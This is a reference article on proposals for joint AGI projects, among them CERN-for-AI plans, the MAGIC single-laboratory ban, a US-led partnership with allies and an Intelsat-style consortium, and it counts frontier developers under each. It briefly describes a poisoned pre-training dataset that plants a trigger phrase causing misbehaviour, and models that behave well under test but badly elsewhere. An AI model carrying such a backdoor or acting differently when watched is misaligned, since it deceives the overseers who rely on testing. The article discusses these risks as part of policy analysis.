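# Joint AGI projects among allied states

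## What a joint project is, and how to count frontier AI developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, lead the attempt to build it. A joint AGI project is any effort to develop advanced AI, or the means for it, that two or more states fund and oversee together. Proposals range from a single world laboratory with the sole right to train the strongest models to a shared computer centre that lends out its machines. States must share both the funding and the oversight, so a company with shareholders in five countries is not a joint project, and neither is a national laboratory that sells its services abroad.

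Governments have more than one reason to consider a joint AGI project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) addresses middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with real but limited AI resources, and presents a partnership as a way for them to keep their sovereignty and gain influence in global AI governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) focuses more on security. It proposes four institutions, including a partnership of the United States with its allies, and relies on access to advanced AI chips to attract states. Much of a joint project's effect on safety depends on how many separate frontier developers there would be once it existed, and neither motive determines that number. The project could absorb the existing developers, add one more, or leave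 the number unchanged.

### Base models, the frontier and lineages

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Skilled people combine these, first choosing how many layers the neural network will have, what data it will learn from and how many times it will go over each item. They then train the network, which for a language model means having it predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it from the internet. After each error, training slightly adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it does. This first and largest stage is called pre-training, and engineers measure its compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. The resulting base model contains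 a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers train it further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, until it works as an assistant or a programmer.

The frontier is the level of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It moves as better models appear, so a model can drop off it without changing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead defines frontier systems as those with larger training runs than any so far. The two definitions mostly cover the same models, because performance has improved fairly predictably with compute. They differ when a project uses a record amount of compute badly, or when a developer with better algorithms matches the most capable models with less compute. Capability seems the better measure here, because a model's danger comes from what it can do.

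A frontier AI model must also be general-purpose. In October 2026 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the French company Mistral announced a model called Flare. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, it will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text, and CERN intends it to replace some of the specialised programs that now identify particles. Flare could become the world's best system for identifying particles and still be far from the frontier of general-purpose AI.

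A lineage is a succession of models that one developer independently trains from scratch with its own methods, staff and data. OpenAI's GPT models form one lineage and Anthropic's Claude models another. It is better to count lineages than models because one company's successive models are far from independent attempts. They share code, data and working habits, and so probably blind spots.

Many organisations offer a model under their own name without having a lineage. Some developers publish their models' weights ("open weights"), which anyone can download and train further. The resulting model may work well in a new language and respond quite differently in conversation, but its builder has done only the last and usually the cheapest part of the work. Most of the model's knowledge comes from the original developer, as do any faults from pre-training. For example, if someone planted text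 in the original data that makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, and fifty ministries each tuned that model for their own purposes, every version would have the fault unless the tuning happened to remove it. The ministries could not search the original data for the planted text because they would not have that data.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a less obvious case because the weights are new. The developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model picks up much of the stronger model's skill, along with errors and evasions in its answers. A developer that relies on distillation alone will tend to stay behind the model it copies.

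There is no sharp line between independence and reliance on another developer's models. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, so every developer unintentionally trains on some of its rivals' output, and few publish how much they collect on purpose. As a practical test, a project belongs to another developer's lineage if it could not produce a next generation at the same level by itself after that developer stopped releasing models.

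### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Many proposals for joint projects are called a "CERN for AI", but the label is of little help in counting developers. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first proposing the idea in public, at a summit in the city in 2017. The comparison is attractive because European states founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, each member state has one vote in CERN's governing council, which decides by simple majority. But CERN's rivals in building large accelerators were other publicly funded laboratories, not private companies. In AI, companies already own the machines and the models, and a new body would have to match them, borrow them or take them over.

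The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". They have different aims: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to make Europe competitive in compute, or a joint project that builds frontier models. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the competing descriptions into five concepts and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. Two people can therefore both support a CERN for AI and agree on almost no policy.

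The public counterweight is among the older versions. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has promoted the idea since 2018. Its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, together with research and "pre-competitive" development. CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics asked for €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business. Science|Business also described a more modest candidate, EDIRAS, an institute for the use of AI in science, which a Commission source expected to begin as a pilot within the EU's research programme. A public laboratory of this kind is hard to classify in advance, because it might one day train a frontier model or might only supply scientists with computing time and smaller models.

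Heads of government have taken up the shared-computing version. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced very large data centres, or "gigafactories", and said that Europe wanted to replicate the success of CERN. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, wondered whether it could join. A Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Switzerland has meanwhile launched its own project with the "CERN for AI" label, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes it as a decentralised network for pooling compute, data and talent.

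Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists what CLAIRE, now called Cairne, thinks made CERN work, including a founding treaty, purely public funding that lasts longer than political terms, and independence from industry and the Commission. A programme of data centres does not meet that standard. This is a fair criticism of the institutional design, but it does not affect the number of developers, which depends on who trains which models in the data centres.

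A safety institute would train few or no frontier models. Chatham House considers a body that would produce tests of model robustness, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases, which companies may undersupply because they bring in no profit. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, also wants an international body for research into AI risk, and draws on CERN and the UN's climate panel for its design. Chatham House expects that such an institute would not control the most capable systems, so it would need companies to give it access to their models and training data, which they have commercial reasons to refuse. It might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the risks first appear.

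The remaining kind is a laboratory that builds frontier models, and the label covers two nearly opposite plans for one. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes a European institution with €30–35 billion over three years for competitive computing infrastructure. American and Chinese developers would continue their own work alongside it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on policy, proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, though he is not certain that this is the right plan.

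The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a stricter design, in which one facility would host all frontier training runs. A separate international agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment could import enough chips to accumulate large amounts of compute. Enforcement would rely on three properties of computing hardware described by Sastry and colleagues: large computing sites are easy to detect, authorities can count chips and withhold them, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and much harder to control.

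### The counting rule

So a supporter of a CERN for AI may want a world with one frontier developer or a world with one more than today. A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps the plans apart. The rule is this reference's own and comes from none of the proposals:

N after = N before + j − a

N is the number of independent lineages at the frontier. The term j is 1 if the project trains its own base model at the frontier, and 0 otherwise. The term a is the number of frontier lineages that end, or merge into the project, because of it. With an illustrative N of 8, the main possibilities are as follows.

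| What the project does | j | a | N after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes the sole permitted developer, and all eight others stop | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Merges two of the eight into a joint laboratory | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Runs a shared data centre or a safety institute | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tunes models from another developer's open weights | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Builds a new frontier laboratory beside the others | 1 | 0 | 9 |

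MAGIC, a proposal for a single laboratory with exclusive rights, belongs in the first row, and the European plan for a frontier laboratory belongs in the last.

The rule is crude, and some cases need care. Companies that are all behind the frontier when they merge add nothing to a, however many there are. If their joint venture then reaches the frontier, N rises by one, even though there are fewer firms. The value of j can also change over time. For example, if a laboratory reaches the frontier once but cannot pay for the next generation, N goes from 8 to 9 and back to 8.

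The term a is harder to observe than it appears from the table, because it covers only the companies that give up frontier training because of a project, and companies also give it up for other reasons. Some of the exits a project causes would come late. For instance, a subsidised laboratory might hire away the staff of a weak private one, which then stops two years later. The rule also leaves out one effect. A start-up might reach the frontier by renting machines from a shared data centre that trains nothing itself, and N would then rise although j and a are both 0. Where that seems likely, it has to be recorded as a separate, indirect addition.

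### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

The real value of N depends on how close to the best model a developer must be to count. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests and combines the results in one index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in late September 2026, with 58 points. Three weeks earlier, the company's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an older Anthropic model at 53 each. The strongest open-weight models came from China. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) put Xiaomi at about 46 on the same index, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot, scored 45 and 44.

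A strict count might therefore include only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A generous one would add xAI, Meta and the best three or four Chinese developers, for a total of eight or nine. That total assumes they are all independent in the sense above, which outsiders cannot fully check. Neither count includes Mistral. CNA calls it Europe's best chance to catch up with American and Chinese competitors, which implies it has not yet done so, although the company says an open-weight model due on 27 October can challenge its rivals.

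Compute is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, China had about 15%, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's capacity and the shares may have changed since, so the figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. On these estimates, a joint project that includes the United States starts with most of the world's AI compute within its members' borders, while a project made up of middle powers has to draw on the remaining tenth, which is also needed for other uses.

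### Why the number matters for misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and a capable one could do great harm before anyone stopped it. Having few developers reduces the pressure to race. A laboratory can test a model for six months without fearing that a rival will release first, and a sole developer could stop altogether if the tests went badly. But a sole developer relies on one set of methods. If these produce models that behave well under test and badly elsewhere, every model in use has the same flaw, and there is no equally skilled laboratory with a differently built model to notice it. Whoever directs the sole developer also holds a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. A council with one vote for each state, as at CERN, would spread that power among governments.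 This safeguard is untested for AI, since CERN's council governs physics research, which gives no member much chance to dominate the others.

Having more developers adds variety, but it also raises the chance that at least one of them fails. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one developer, 34% for eight and 37% for nine. The ninth developer alone adds about three percentage points. If it also intensifies the race and raises every developer's risk from 5% to 6%, the total becomes 43%, with most of the increase coming from the racing. These numbers are only illustrative, and independence is a doubtful assumption because developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their failures would probably be correlated. For a given risk per developer, correlation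 lowers the chance that at least one fails, but it also reduces the benefit of variety. The calculation also assumes that a single failure is enough for catastrophe. If sound systems from other developers could detect and contain a bad one, having more developers would offer some protection. The case for having several depends largely on whether they could do this before the damage became irreversible.

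## MAGIC, a single permitted developer

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the plan that would absorb the most developers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* calls for one international laboratory with sole permission to develop advanced AI, and the states that joined would ban everyone else from developing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens an AI monopoly to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for an AI treaty named after the Baruch Plan, acknowledges that the original plan failed.

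Hausenloy and colleagues think auditing finished models, as some governance proposals would do, is too late because a system may gain dangerous abilities during training. They conclude that someone must watch training and be able to stop it, and that all of it must therefore happen in one central facility. Their argument doesn't require a single facility, since inspectors could also watch training runs at several companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends something closer to that, with oversight of development above a compute threshold. The better argument for a single facility is that it would end the race between companies.

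### What the laboratory would be like

MAGIC would have a mandate to build advanced AI safely, however long that took. Its researchers would start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant roughly the level of GPT-4. They would look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits, and try to match existing capabilities with a system they could prove safe. They would slowly build more capable systems if this succeeded, and stop and wait for new evidence if it failed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and that such designs would probably perform worse than ordinary ones for the same effort.

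Security would be very tight. The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison for disclosing classified information. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar work after they left. The paper suggests a neutral site such as Singapore. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

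Any state could join, and members would share the benefits, including the economic gains. The proposal predicts that the first results would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would follow if they were safe enough. Because open membership conflicts with tight security, the proposal calls for many states to join the ban but few people to work on the most sensitive research. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. A small state would give up any prospect of building advanced AI itself in exchange for a share of the gains and some influence over the laboratory, though its own scientists might never be allowed inside.

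### The ban on everyone else

Each signatory would require cloud-computing providers to block training runs above a fixed size, for which the MAGIC paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. Providers already track the size of their customers' runs, so, according to the paper, domestic enforcement would need no new monitoring. National authorities would monitor and audit runs between a lower "Frontier Threshold" and this limit, but would not forbid them. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of AI chips and withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

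Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, adds detail to the scheme. The text addresses the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, though this version carries a date of September 2025. It keeps 10^24 FLOP as a "moratorium threshold" that only MAGIC may cross. Above a lower "danger threshold", a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Smaller projects would go on as before. MAGIC would revise the moratorium threshold over time. If it set the threshold too high, someone else could build AGI legally, and if it set it too low, it would hold up harmless work. (Miotti's text has these two cases the wrong way round.)

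Governments would also prepare a "kill switch", meaning the monitoring, alarms and legal authority to halt a training run or withdraw a model from the public. Miotti wants regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month. Miotti describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, and developers have long since passed it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and class both as near-frontier models of 2025.

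### What would happen to an existing laboratory

Suppose an American company is selling a frontier model and training a larger one when the United States joins MAGIC. Its cloud provider would stop the training run. If the company owned its data centre, the government would have to enforce the compute limit itself. The company could train a new model below the limit, but it would probably be worse than the one it already sells.

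The fate of that product is less clear. Hausenloy and colleagues would restrict training, so the company might still be able to sell a finished model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a companion text that Miotti helped to draft, is stricter. Under its second article, states would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the threshold. Read literally, the article would take today's leading models off the market.

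The company's researchers could apply to MAGIC. Under the proposal, applicants would be selected for expertise and checked for security risks and conflicts of interest. Selection would also seek a spread of nationalities, so an entire team would be unlikely to move together. Other staff could continue the company's narrow AI work, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, which the ban would not cover. Some might do safety research, perhaps with computing power lent by MAGIC.

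MAGIC would need at least some of the company's weights, code and data to begin experiments on the largest existing models, but Hausenloy and colleagues set out no procedure for obtaining them and do not discuss compensation. Most model lineages would therefore end, and MAGIC would inherit some of the people who worked on them and perhaps a model.

The reduction in frontier developers comes entirely from the ban. If states built MAGIC with the same staff and budget but passed no ban, the companies would carry on, and by the counting rule eight frontier developers would become nine. MAGIC might not even become the ninth, because a laboratory that stops whenever it cannot prove safety would soon fall behind the frontier, and the MAGIC proposal itself expects unsafe systems to win in a competitive market. A ban without a laboratory would end all eight lineages just as surely, but it would leave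 no developer instead of one.

The ban also affects only developers in countries that adopt it. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine it might begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and Miotti wants one major country to go first. If the United States acted alone, the number of lineages, generously counted at eight or nine, would fall to the three or four in China, which would then take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

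### Later plans

The companion treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, separates the ban from the laboratory. The ban would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, with the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP and the danger threshold at 10^21. Members would only promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would verify compliance and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, and until then nobody would have permission to build it.

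*A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, a campaign group with which Miotti is affiliated, has a similar order. In the first phase, countries pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. They then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining those laws. They turn to the science of building powerful AI under human control only in the last phase. The plan does include a joint body like MAGIC, called GUARD, but the prohibition comes first. One commenter took the plan's core idea to be an AI version of the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

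None of MAGIC's three authors seems to have published a revised position in 2026. The September 2025 version of *Taking control* is probably the best guide to Miotti's view, and it still recommends MAGIC with the same limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Other campaigners have chosen different limits. In one example from the essay Keep the Future Human, the cap is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher, and the US government begins by asking companies to stop any larger run. The number of developers depends heavily on the cap. If it were above the companies' current training runs, they would all stay independent at first and be affected only when they tried larger runs.

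Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, keep the limit at 10^24 FLOP and exempt no laboratory. The United States and China would lead the agreement they propose through an executive council. Authorities would monitor any run above 10^22 FLOP, and states would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as an alternative but reject it because nobody, including the staff of an international project, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

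### Objections and replies

A state outside the ban could try to overtake MAGIC while other states held back. To prevent this, Miotti proposes giving members technical expertise and imposing export controls on chips and, if necessary, sanctions on outsiders. This could work against most states, since a few firms dominate the chip supply chain. It is much less convincing for China, which already has frontier developers, and any such plan probably needs China as a founding member.

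*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a different reply: under some conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest, so the state needs no outside pressure to accept one. Its game-theoretic model compares the payoffs of racing and pausing for rival superpowers, given their capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty. According to the paper, the room for such a moratorium currently appears limited, though there are signs of change.

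States might also sign the agreement and then fail to enforce it. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses cases from China's technology, financial and energy policy to argue that enforcement can break down inside a signatory. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", a strong assumption for a one-party state. Verification by other members, which Hausenloy and colleagues also want, would help only if foreign inspectors could see what the local regulator overlooked.

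The thousand H100 chips that could reach the limit in a month would cost some $31 million, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Many organisations could afford that, so they would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. To find hidden sites, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. A low limit helps because a cheat who wanted to train at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would need 100,000 chips for a month, and a site of that size is hard to hide.

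Better algorithms would shrink this margin. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit would not pause AI development at all, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below it. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, and the companion treaty provides for a review at least once a year. But each reduction would extend the ban to smaller companies and universities, and states would have to agree again each time.

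Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithmic research. That addresses the problem more directly but is far more intrusive, since inspectors would have to interview scientists as well as count chips. MAGIC could also make the erosion worse. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to look for ways to get the same capability from smaller opaque models, and they warn that anyone who obtained these methods could apply them to the largest existing models and make them much more capable.

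A single laboratory is also a single point of failure. The MAGIC paper accepts that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and briefly mentions a remedy: a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This looks like a better design, because the laboratories could check one another without a commercial race if they trained separate base models with different methods. However, secrets could leak from each additional site.

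Miotti presents MAGIC as democratic oversight of a technology that a few companies now direct, but neither he nor the 2023 paper explains how member states would vote. Finke notes that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory, which gives states a reason not to create one. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation control computing resources while every participating nation keeps its own means of monitoring and halting dangerous development. This would make it harder for the organisation to seize power, but it would also let one government stop the work for reasons unrelated to safety.

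It is also unclear whether states would ever agree to MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the laws a ban would require. They cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent a safe substitute for today's AI. Under Miotti's timetable, most major AI powers would have signed a treaty within 12 months of the 2023 summit, but none did. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their own proposed agreement did not yet exist.

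### Inspections before a laboratory

Some people who share the fears behind MAGIC think the laboratory is a distraction. They argue that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not fix. They also expect merging rival companies to be harder than founding an inspectorate, because the companies' leaders would resist giving up control. They therefore want states to agree on red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, and then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify compliance. A joint laboratory could follow later, but they don't consider it necessary.

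The strongest point in favour of this order is that governments may adopt only half of the plan. A laboratory is popular because it brings jobs and prestige, whereas a ban brings costs. Politicians who take up MAGIC may well keep the laboratory and drop the ban, and so fund one more competitor. Half of the other plan, a ban with weak inspections, would at least not add a developer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which restates the case for its agreement, also argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, an international laboratory would be as dangerous as a private one unless it found different methods.

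The historical precedents for setting rules before creating an institution are weaker than supporters suggest. They cite the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA began in 1957, more than a decade before that treaty, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence. The ozone agreements fit better, because the Vienna Convention of 1985 preceded the detailed controls of the Montreal Protocol. But Finke points out that the convention contained no binding limits on emissions, and that AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

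A ban that exempts no developer also needs a way to end. Finke reports that Scher and colleagues would make a globally monitored development project one of the conditions for lifting their ban, so a body like MAGIC could return at that stage. Finke thinks this condition would be easy to verify, but notes that such a project has little precedent, would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and would address the risks only indirectly. If the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the ban in force by refusing. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

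Including the laboratory from the start could give states more reason to join. Hausenloy and colleagues expect states to join partly for a share in the benefits, and a ban alone offers them only safety. Researchers may also need to work with powerful systems to learn how to control them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. These advantages depend on a ban being in place. Without one, the laboratory would have to compete with other developers, and its members would have a stake in continuing development. If states had a working ban, they could add a laboratory whenever they agreed on one.

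## A project led by the United States with its allies

On the generous count, five of the eight or nine frontier lineages are American, and firms in allied countries make most of the chips and equipment that these five depend on. The United States and its allies could therefore end more than half of the lineages on their own, without the worldwide ban that MAGIC would need. Two designs describe in some detail how a joint project might do this.

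In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership of governments and companies that would draw in private developers by buying up the chips they need. A later proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes a project that would work rather like a company with states as the main shareholders.

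### A public-private partnership

Belfield would invite liberal democracies that have something the project needs, such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies could include the leading American developers, the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, and for this reason he thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better model than CERN. The United States leads that programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies receive work, technology and early deliveries according to what they pay. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

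Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely. The US government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the companies or seize them, and it has run few such projects in recent decades. Instead, companies would join as partners and keep the chance to profit, while the government would find land and electricity and protect the site from foreign spies. He expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from $10–100 million in 2024 to $10–100 billion within a decade. The computers would cost about ten times as much as the run. At that price even the largest companies might want to share the risk, but they would have much less reason to join if they could keep paying by themselves.

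The partnership would grow in five phases. States would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because private developers would already have bought the current one. The pilot would then build a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model on it. If this went well, members would pay for a larger cluster and a new model every one to two years. In the fourth phase the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and in the fifth it would become a forum for arms-control agreements with adversaries.

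Members could send requests to a central service, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive the models' weights, adapt them and sell access. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. The licensed companies would have no model lineages of their own.

If the partner companies lent staff to the pilot while continuing their own training, the partnership would at first add a developer, raising the number of lineages from eight to nine. The number would fall only in the fourth phase, when chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Older chips would go to licensed firms later. Belfield would not ban private training, but he expects this allocation of chips to take the West from "perhaps four projects to perhaps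 one". If governments lost interest after the third phase, the extra developer would remain.

American law may already allow something like this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government alone and points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies towards national defence. By taking the necessary computing power for its own project, the government might in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The rule would have to cover TSMC's production as well as Nvidia's sales, because Google designs its own chips. Companies would also keep the chips they already had, so absorption would probably take at least one chip generation.

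### Regulation, inspection and control of chips

Belfield presents the partnership alongside three other institutions that would make it much easier to enforce. National regulators would require companies to report training runs above a threshold (10^26 FLOP in 2024), assess the risks beforehand and improve their security. The regulators would later audit data centres and decide whether a company could release a high-risk model. An International AI Agency would harmonise these rules and check that states applied them. The agency could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test models.

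The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would allow only states with rules certified by the agency to import advanced chips. Members would register each chip, track its owners and carry out random audits. Later chips might contain hardware that blocks a large training run until several parties approve it. Joining the agreement could be a condition for joining the partnership.

Without these institutions, a developer that the partnership cut off could move to what Belfield calls a "compute haven", buy chips there and continue. The regulators would detect secret training runs at home, the agency would inspect the licensed companies, and the chip agreement would close the havens. Belfield expects the whole arrangement to take years or decades. One early part of it, the executive order that required developers to share safety results, is already gone. According to Hastings-Woodhouse,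 the United States overturned the order, which was the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier development.

### What the allies could withhold

The US government might prefer to build AGI alone, but Belfield argues that its allies could hinder such a project. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and especially Taiwan control steps in chip production that the United States cannot yet replace. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. If Washington shut these countries out, they could withhold their resources and combine them in a project of their own. Belfield suggests building it around the €100 billion that the European Commission was reportedly considering for AI research. Even if the rival project failed, the American one would lose time relative to China.

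The threat is not very convincing, and Belfield calls an allied project "very much a second-best alternative". Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection, and he doubts that they could replace it themselves or get it from Britain and France. The allies would also need substitutes for American chip designs. A delay in deliveries by one or two suppliers seems more plausible than a complete break, and might be enough to win concessions. If the allies carried out the full threat and succeeded, they would add another frontier developer, a problem that any consortium without the United States has to face.

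Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and to consult its allies without giving them votes. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard. Allies could leave the project, but they could not take back the chips they had supplied. Once they had joined, their bargaining power would come mainly from the project's need for new chips every one to two years, and it would shrink if the United States learned to make its own.

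### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies formal rights. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other states, including China, could join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

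The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which are those that had not attacked members or trained large models without permission. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only states could vote, in proportion to their shares. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include the choice of laboratory, the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and the release of a model or its weights.

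The consent of the founders is a more important safeguard than the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were left out of the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Only the need for five other founders' consent would then restrain it. Forethought's summary includes this requirement, but its draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so allies who signed the draft as written might have no veto.

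Two technical safeguards would limit the United States further. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder could shut down the data centres with a switch. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could use them without two-thirds of the founders. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the shutdown switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

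Private companies would do the technical work. The project would hire one or more, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models and could license them back for commercial use. The larger runs are meant to give the project a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. They would also bring AGI closer, a drawback Forethought accepts in exchange for more control.

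It is unclear how complete the monopoly would be. Forethought first says that members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but later says that they would stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty is narrower still, and would let members train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and inspectors verified that the model would not gain a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A ban on all outside frontier training would end the companies' model lineages, whereas the draft treaty would let a company continue its lineage by training larger models for medicine or law.

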